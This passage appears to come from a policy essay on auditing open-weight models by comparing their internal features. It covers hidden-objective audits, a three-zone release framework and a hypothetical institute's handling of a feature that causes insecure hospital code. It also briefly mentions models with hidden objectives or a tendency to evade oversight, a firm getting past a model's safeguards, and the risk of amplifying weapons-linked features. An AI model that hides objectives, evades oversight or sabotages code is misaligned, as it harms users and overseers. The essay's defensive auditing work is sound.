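Rao and colleagues also describe an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Outside auditors of open-weight models would often lack such samples too.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The voluntary framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026 is written specifically for open-weight models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones:

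- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for modified copies, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, so the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** the risk is unacceptable, so the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

A developer chooses a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. No formula combines these factors. The last is especially hard to judge, because published weights reach both countries with strong defences and countries with weak ones.

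Tse and colleagues come closest to asking for evidence from a model's internals. They recommend that auditors of open-weight models have full access to weights and internal states, because attackers can modify both and audits should assess what a modified copy could do in the worst case. They don't ask developers to compare a model's features with those of a reference model.

Their list of risks also leaves out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. Model diffing might reveal a hidden tendency to evade oversight, so a developer who used only this list could overlook a reason to compare models. The companion framework for all frontier models does include limits for loss of control.

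### From a flagged feature to a decision

In a hypothetical case that combines these powers, a safety institute compares a new open-weight model with three reference models. In three of five training runs, the DFC finds a feature reserved for the new model and labelled "insecure code in medical software".

The institute first tests whether the feature corresponds to a difference in behaviour. It sends the model 400 requests to write software for hospitals and 400 similar requests for shops. The code has a security flaw in 60 of the hospital cases (15%) and 24 of the shop cases (6%). If the type of customer made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

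The odds need to be that long because the institute is checking many features. If it tested 530 flagged features and accepted any result with odds of one in 20 or longer, it would expect about 27 false findings. Dividing 1/20 by 530 gives a stricter limit of about one in 10,600, which the hospital result meets.

It then suppresses the feature, and the share of flawed hospital code falls to 7%. Suppressing a random direction by the same amount leaves the share at 14%. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the problem. The reference models write equally secure code for both kinds of customer, so the task doesn't explain the difference.

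The institute also checks whether the model's base has the feature. If it does, the flaw probably affects other models built on that base, and the institute should notify the base model's developer too. In this case, the base doesn't have the feature.

Next, the institute sends the developer its prompts, the model's answers, and the exact model version and settings it used. The developer can then reproduce the result without training a crosscoder, though it may not respond. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, told Moonshot it had got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, and that Moonshot had not replied.

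How long the institute should wait before publishing depends on whether the weights are public. In software security, researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If only vetted partners have the model, a similar delay makes sense, because the developer can fix the flaw before anyone else downloads the model. The developer could retrain it, or offer it only through an API while investigating. If the developer refuses to do either, a US institute can publish its results but can't stop the release. The Commission may be able to intervene if the developer offers the model in the EU and the flaw puts the developer in breach of its duties.

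If the weights are already public, a long delay in publishing the result mainly harms users. The developer can publish a corrected version, but hospitals running the old one won't know to replace it. The institute should therefore publish the result quickly, along with the prompts, so that anyone can test their own copy. The hosting platform can then put a warning on the model and its derivatives, and hospitals can switch models or review the code more carefully.

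Publishing the direction of a feature linked to weapons knowledge could help people amplify the feature, so the institute should describe the risk publicly in general terms and give the details only to the developer and to companies that run the model. Someone with the weights might still find the feature independently.

Tse and colleagues accept that if a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, this wider group of platforms and companies has to respond. In the hospital case, ending official access would make the flawed model harder to obtain, as Casper and colleagues note, but an unknown number of copies would stay in use.

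### Whether to restrict open weights

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 led to a public dispute over whether the US should restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions" signed by Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Hugging Face, Baseten and Goodfire.

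The signatories argue that open weights let many people find flaws and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They acknowledge that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but don't think this justifies a ban.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. According to The Next Web, he has long held that a developer loses control of a frontier model as soon as it publishes the weights.

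Feature comparisons give some support to both sides. Jiralerspong and Bricken could compare models from four companies only because the weights were public, which supports the signatories' point about outside scrutiny. But finding a flaw doesn't fix the copies people already have, and Amodei is concerned about what happens to those copies.

Özcan and colleagues propose as a compromise that developers open a model in stages, and only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, objects that such caution would leave everyone dependent on a few large companies. It proposes allowing open release by default and restricting a model only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk.

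The two proposals have more in common than this suggests. The commentary's author would, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release, with results sent to bodies such as CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer would also have to document its reasons for releasing the model. The proposals therefore differ mainly on what to do when the evidence is uncertain, as it often is in feature comparisons. If a worrying feature appeared in one run out of three and steering had mixed effects, Özcan and colleagues would presumably want the developer to wait, while the commentary's author would let it release the model and disclose the finding.

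MacCarthy argues that most people get open-weight models through platforms such as Hugging Face or large cloud companies, which US law can reach. This is a reply to the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. A ban would probably reduce ordinary use a great deal, but it would do much less to stop a well-funded group abroad, so MacCarthy also wants an agreement with China.

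### Rivals as auditors

Anthropic promoted the main feature comparison between developers' models, and the researchers used its model Claude to label the features and judge the results. Anthropic also competes with all four companies whose models they examined. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". He believes many of their safety concerns are genuine, but that cheaper open-weight models also threaten their business. He would prefer legal duties like those in the EU to standards the companies set for each other.

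Anyone can check the findings, because the weights are public and Jiralerspong and Bricken released their training code. This is an advantage over audits of closed models, but a second team that also used Claude as the judge could repeat the same bias. It would be better to have models from several developers label and rate the features, and to examine where they disagree. An independent body should also decide which features count as concerning, since that choice affects which companies look bad.

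AI companies have the computing power for this work and employ many of the people who know how to do it, so excluding rivals altogether would make it harder to find suspicious features. A rival can usefully report such a feature as long as somebody else decides whether the finding is correct and what to do about it.

### Whose politics sets the baseline

A feature comparison can show that two models differ politically, but not which of them is neutral. The crosscoder could find the same two features whichever model an auditor uses as the reference. An auditor who uses Llama would see Qwen's Party alignment feature as a departure from normal, while one who uses Qwen would see Llama's American exceptionalism feature that way.

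Governments also disagree about what a model should do. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models and focus largely on controlling content. A feature that an American regulator treats as censorship might therefore help a Chinese developer comply with the law.

One response is to leave politics out and compare models only for risks that most governments recognise, such as help with biological weapons. This would make international cooperation easier, but it would ignore political differences that matter to users, who may not know that a model avoids certain subjects or favours one government's view.

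Auditors could instead report political features without ranking them. They could use reference models from several countries, publish the features each model has and the others lack, and show the passages each label is based on. A newspaper in Taiwan and a government office in Beijing might then use the same report to choose different models.
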